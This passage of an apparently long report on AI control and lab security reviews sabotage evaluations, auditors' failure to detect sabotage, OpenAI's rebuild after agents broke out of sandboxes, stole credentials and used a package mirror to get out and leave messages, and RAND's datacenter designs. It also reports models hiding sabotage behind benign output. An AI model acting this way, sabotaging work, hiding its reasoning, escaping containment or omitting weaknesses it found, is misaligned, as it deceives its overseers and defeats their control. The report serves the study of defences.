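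Anthropic adds that a model that attempted sabotage once would probably do so again, giving its monitors more than one chance to catch it. The supporting calculation assumes that a model decides independently at each of many opportunities. Under that assumption, the chance of exactly one attempt is at most about 37%. The remaining probability covers both no attempts and two or more.

But this doesn't quite support the conclusion. Cases with no attempts account for 37 of those 63 percentage points, and about 58% of the cases with any sabotage involve a single attempt. The argument is stronger for a model that attempts sabotage more often. With an average of three attempts, about 84% of the cases with any sabotage involve more than one.

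The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models would attempt sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. A later round, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, used 297 scenarios and four Claude models. None of the models sabotaged research unprompted.

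The institute then had each model take over a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, it would discuss sabotage in its private reasoning but present the work as harmless. These situations are artificial, but agents in a research environment do take over one another's work.

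When UK AISI prompted all four models to distinguish the test scenarios from real use, they could do so reliably. They might therefore behave differently in a real company, which weakens the reassuring result. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations in which models sabotaged work by covertly changing code or mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that models can behave this way, but don't measure how often they do.

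If a model sabotaged research, reviewers might well miss it. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert human researcher play a misaligned model. The researcher worked on 10 new AI safety questions, producing 10 honest and 12 sabotaged projects. Then 25 auditors carried out 104 audits, with 90 minutes of working time for each. They had the code, results and activity logs, and could use AI assistants and run further experiments.

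In pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged project 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. They fully identified 17% of the individual acts of sabotage they could have found. Claude Fable 5.1, without being able to run experiments, scored 73% and 32% on the same measures, but the study was too small to show that it was better than people.

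The study may make detection look harder than it would be at an AI developer. The saboteur knew the honest result before starting each sabotaged version, which a real agent might not know. The auditors also couldn't read the saboteur's thoughts, whereas a developer can often read a model's reasoning. One person carried out all the sabotage, so the results may not apply to other strategies.

Even so, the findings are a problem for Anthropic's argument that catching a small share of attempts would be enough. It expects that one discovery would lead staff to search for similar cases and undo most of the damage, but staff first have to recognise the sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits that raised an alarm would involve real sabotage. Staff would have to investigate around 60 false alarms for each real case, and might still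 not learn what the agent had done.

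## Securing the components and how far that can be trusted

If reviewers often miss sabotage, a developer has more reason to limit what its agents can access. These limits can keep a misaligned agent from breaking into other systems, copying out the weights or starting a hidden deployment, though they can't make its work honest. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a developer sets these limits, because it rebuilt much of its research security after the breach of July 2026.

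### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI designed its new architecture on the assumption that any workload, service or machine may already be compromised. For each group of changes, OpenAI gives a lesson from the incident, which the table restates as an assumption that failed. The plan covers credentials and stored weights only briefly, so those two rows are based on OpenAI's account of what happened.

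| Change | Assumption that failed | What disproved it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | A container keeps code away from the machine beneath it | Agents took over a machine that ran their containers |
| Two independent network layers | An agent with no direct internet connection is offline | Agents reached the internet through the package mirror |
| Boundaries that workloads can't alter | Code inside a boundary can't redraw it | Agents used stolen credentials to create new connection points |
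| Separate credentials | A shared credential for fetching packages can do little harm | Agents used it to gain administrator control |
| Isolated or replaced shared services | A supporting service doesn't need to be a security barrier | The package mirror became both a way out and a message board |
| Restricted weight storage | Staff know where every copy of a model is in use | OpenAI found another checkpoint days after its lockdown |
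| Rapid shutdown | Staff who receive an alarm will stop the run | Staff on call in June let the run continue |
| Continuous security testing | A sandbox that has passed its tests is safe | Agents combined flaws that nobody had known about |

### Sandboxes and networks

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring every job in its research container service to run in a micro virtual machine, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. The August plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which limits the damage from flaws like the one agents used to take over a machine on July 19. That flaw was already public, so installing updates promptly might also have stopped the agents.

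The breach gives some reason to think this layer works. The two agents that broke out of their sandboxes on July 9 gained full control of the virtual machine around them, but OpenAI doesn't report that either escaped it.

Virtual machines make some research harder. An agent that tunes software for particular chips needs close access to the hardware, and a virtual machine can restrict that access or distort the agent's timing measurements. Virtual machines also slow down training runs that create huge numbers of short-lived environments.

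OpenAI now limits network access at both the sandbox and the cluster around it. If someone misconfigures one layer, the other should still block the connection. A second layer might have prevented the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which a configuration mistake left supposedly offline tests connected to the internet.

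How much a second layer adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each layer has a one-in-ten chance of having a gap that an agent can use. If the gaps arise independently, the chance that both layers fail is one in a hundred, but it stays close to one in ten if one administrator account controls both layers or if both exempt the same service. OpenAI's controls had such an exemption for the package mirror.

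OpenAI has tried to remove such common weaknesses. It deleted the private links between its container service and its web cache, and it blocked the creation of new internet-facing connection points. Gateways and separate firewalls now enforce the rules, so a compromised workload can't change them. OpenAI wants even an agent that controls a whole cluster to find few or no paths out.

OpenAI now lets high-risk workloads reach the web only through a cached service, and only when a specific workflow needs it. It decides case by case whether other research can use the service to fetch live pages. Under these rules, an agent can still read stored documentation, but it needs an exception to follow a new link or download an unfamiliar dataset.

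Tighter limits can also create more tasks like the one that led to the May incident, which needed files the agent had no permitted way to get. A developer that cuts off internet access without removing the tasks that depend on it will give more agents a reason to try to get around the restriction. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, which should make such attempts less likely if the training works.

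### Credentials and shared services

Giving each run its own credential avoids the problems of a shared one, and the credential can expire when the task ends and allow only what the task needs. But OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror accepted some requests with no credential, and agents used such requests to leave messages. Separate credentials help only if a service rejects any request that lacks one, as the zero-trust approach in the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson would require.

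In its plan, OpenAI promises to monitor identities and permissions more closely across its research systems, though it doesn't mention a credential for each run. Issuing separate credentials would be a lot of administration for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents on one test. It would also slow open-ended research, because an agent that discovers mid-task that it needs another dataset would have to wait for a person or program to widen its permissions.

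The shared services required more drastic changes. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then took the package mirror out of its container service. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

Without a mirror, a developer can install common libraries in the sandbox before the agent starts. This works well for routine jobs, since most training scripts use the same few libraries, but badly for an agent that must compare unfamiliar tools or reproduce a paper that depends on an old package version.

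### The weights

OpenAI has locked away the family of models behind the attack and tightened access to model weights generally. But storage rules protect weights only until the inference server loads them, which it must do to run the model.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have described a way to protect weights at that point, called confidential inference. The weights stay encrypted except inside servers that have been verified as trustworthy. In systems of this type, the server's hardware measures the software it has started and signs the result. A separate key service releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches an approved version. An agent that copied the encrypted weights could not run them, and an agent that altered the inference software before the server started it would not get the key.

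The weak point is the list of approved versions. If an agent hides a flaw in the inference software and the company approves the change, the hardware check will pass because the flawed version is on the list. The list also slows down legitimate work, because engineers who improve inference software may test many versions a day, and each needs approval before it can open the real weights. Engineers could run most tests on a less valuable model, but studies of the newest model need its real weights.

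### Stopping a run and testing the defences

OpenAI had to stop its hacking tests in several steps in July. It ended the active runs, disabled ExploitGym across its systems, and finally blocked the test from starting. It is now building tools that can halt every run of a given type, or every run that uses a particular agent or task, anywhere in the company.

OpenAI has also changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Its goal is for monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the alarm in June would probably have led to a pause. OpenAI is working on automatic termination for alerts that nobody answers.

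False alarms will be expensive because pausing a large training run leaves costly chips idle. A developer might respond by making its monitors less sensitive, which would undo some of the benefit.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the breach. It now plans to have its own models attack its research environment continuously, since a small change to one system can open a gap in another. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman reports that AI already does the first assessment of almost all the company's security alerts. He wants systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once.

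Using agents as security testers raises the problem of authorised work again. The tester needs detailed knowledge of the company's weaknesses, and a misaligned one could leave the most useful weakness out of its report. Staff could plant known flaws and count how many the agent reports, but an agent that recognised the planted flaws could report those and omit a real one.

Alongside these barriers, OpenAI now monitors agents' full activity, including their written reasoning, and tests a model's alignment before allowing internal use.

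The changes have slowed OpenAI's research considerably. In its first disclosure, OpenAI accepted that stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August until they could meet a tougher standard, including hacking research and work on Astra, OpenAI's next model. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. These delays are at least partly a one-off result of rebuilding in a hurry, but the need to ask for exceptions will remain.

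### RAND's design for inference datacenters

Three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, the US research institute RAND published a much stricter proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). It describes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, designed to protect them from the most advanced nation-state attackers. The design aims for Security Level 5, the top of a scale RAND introduced in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines this level as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

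RAND divides the facility into partitions, so that an intruder who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the rest. Data diodes carry data between partitions in one direction only. A diode might consist of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Even an intruder with full administrator access can't reverse it, because no software setting controls the direction.

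Data still has to move between partitions, and RAND wants formal verification of the protocols that move it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Such proofs are hard for large programs, which is one reason to give each component as few features as possible. RAND extends this approach from the initial concept down to the circuits.

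A proof shows only that a component meets its specification, not that the specification is safe. If a package mirror's specification allowed users to choose any internet address, a verified mirror would still have let OpenAI's agents out.

RAND believes developers could build such a datacenter now with proven technology. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for many other uses.

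Most of a research platform falls among those other uses. A research agent's job is to change software, often many times an hour, and each change to a verified component could invalidate its proof. Training also produces a steady stream of new checkpoints and moves huge amounts of data between machines in both directions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts from this difficulty, on the premise that frontier development needs security standards designed for particular uses, productivity and regular updates.

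A developer could still put the inference server in a facility like RAND's and leave the scaffold and execution servers outside. The agents would send prompts in and receive text back, much as they do now. An agent whose code ran outside would find it very hard to reach the weights. But this wouldn't help with experiments that need the weights on the execution server, and it wouldn't stop an unapproved agent loop from sending requests through the normal interface.

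Protecting research knowledge is harder still, because a good idea can fit into a short message that no upload limit would stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, lists the effects on remote work, travel and communication among the drawbacks of strong protection. It adds that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

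RAND names a nation-state as the adversary. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) similarly describes its planning exercise as securing an AI datacenter against loss from a nation-state attacker. Both treat the model as property to protect rather than as a possible threat.

That matters less for the barriers themselves, because a one-way link blocks return traffic whether a spy or a model tries to send it. But unlike an outside attacker, a model starts inside and has a legitimate way to send data out through its replies. The partitions in RAND's datacenter would keep a misaligned model's weights in place, but they wouldn't make its answers safer to use. The model could still write sabotaged code or direct an agent running elsewhere.

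### The 2024 view and the test of December 2026

In the design he wrote for Redwood Research in 2024, Shlegeris was not very worried about several of these attacks. He expected standard security to block a direct attack on an inference server, and basic monitoring there to catch an unapproved agent loop.

The July breach shows that a simple rule can be hard to enforce across a whole network, where other services may offer a way around it. It doesn't directly refute him, though, since no public account describes agents taking over an inference server.

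A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives more reason to doubt the 2024 view. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders worked through the likely threats, reviewed the security of the design and left no deliberate way in. A model could succeed only by finding a weakness they had missed.

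In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 completed runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

Models have also become much better at hacking over the year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier simulation, a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack on Hugging Face, never solved the harder network. OpenAI therefore wrote its August plan after an attack by models that were probably much worse at hacking than the ones it now has to contain.

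The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, but not all of them would help a developer facing its own agent:

| Condition of the test | Would it apply to a research agent inside a developer? |
|---|---|
| The model's cyber safeguards were off | Sometimes, because developers switch them off to measure hacking ability |
| Nobody was defending the network | Not if staff watch for alarms and act on them |
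| A setup error gave the model extra access at the start | Roughly, because a research agent starts with valid access |
| The target was a simulated company network | Only in part, because an inference server needs far fewer connections |

The lack of defenders probably matters most. OpenAI's response rule allows up to an hour between a monitor finding something and a pause, which is about a fifth of the time the fastest run took. Staff who followed the rule would have a good chance of interrupting a similar attack if the monitor flagged one of its early steps. An agent that tried to avoid detection might not trigger an alarm that soon, and the test didn't require stealth.

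Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a less alarming picture of that slightly older model, which also solved the institute's network. Part of the assessment uses real software and hardware instead of a simulated network. In that part, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so some well-protected targets still withstood both models.

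Only the narrowest part of the 2024 view still holds. A server that does one job, accepts requests from a short list of programs and can't open its own connections is still much easier to defend than a company network, so Shlegeris's advice about inference servers still looks sound, although developers now have to test whether it holds in practice. A research environment with job queues, code pipelines and cluster software has many more entry points, and a review by competent engineers is no longer good evidence that a capable model can't find a way in.

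*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The low price also helps defenders. At $168 a run, a developer could attack a network of that size every night for about $61,000 a year, much less than a security engineer costs at a leading AI company. The developer would still have to fix any weaknesses the attacks found.

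### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic relies on the same kinds of barrier as OpenAI. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers security for weights, sandboxes for training and evaluation, review of code changes, and classifiers that can block an agent's actions in internal use. But the company's argument that the risk from misalignment is low begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, rather than with these barriers.

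Anthropic also expresses less confidence in its barriers for the worst case, a model with hidden misalignment that affects everything it does. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if staff already know about the misalignment or if it appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in the worst case.

Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of that part of the report on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

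They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic read the draft before publication. The criticisms are therefore more credible than if Anthropic had edited them, although a reviewer who needs a company's permission may still soften some points.

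If risk is low mainly because models are limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Safety would then depend more on the barriers, which nobody has yet shown to be sufficient. The December hacking test doesn't prove that models have reached that point, because it measured another company's models hacking with nobody watching, while Anthropic's argument depends on how well its own models can avoid detection. Models' skill at breaking in has clearly grown very fast, but the published evidence on stealth is older and thinner.

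A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and drew on much more access to Anthropic's data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI that automates AI research.

### What the law requires

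Most transparency rules apply when a developer releases a model, but California and the European Union also have rules relevant to what happens inside the company.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

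SB 53 leaves the choice of security measures to the developer. A company that described a research environment like the one OpenAI had before the breach, and ran it as described, would probably comply.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft or escape of model weights counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. If a model copied itself out and hurt nobody, the incident might still qualify under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls or monitoring. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

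The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its section on insider threats covers models that exfiltrate themselves or commit sabotage, and recommends sandboxes where appropriate. Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including self-exfiltration, within five days of learning about them.

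The code therefore comes closer than SB 53 to treating a model as a possible adversary. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market. A research model that never leaves the company, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, may fall outside the Act.
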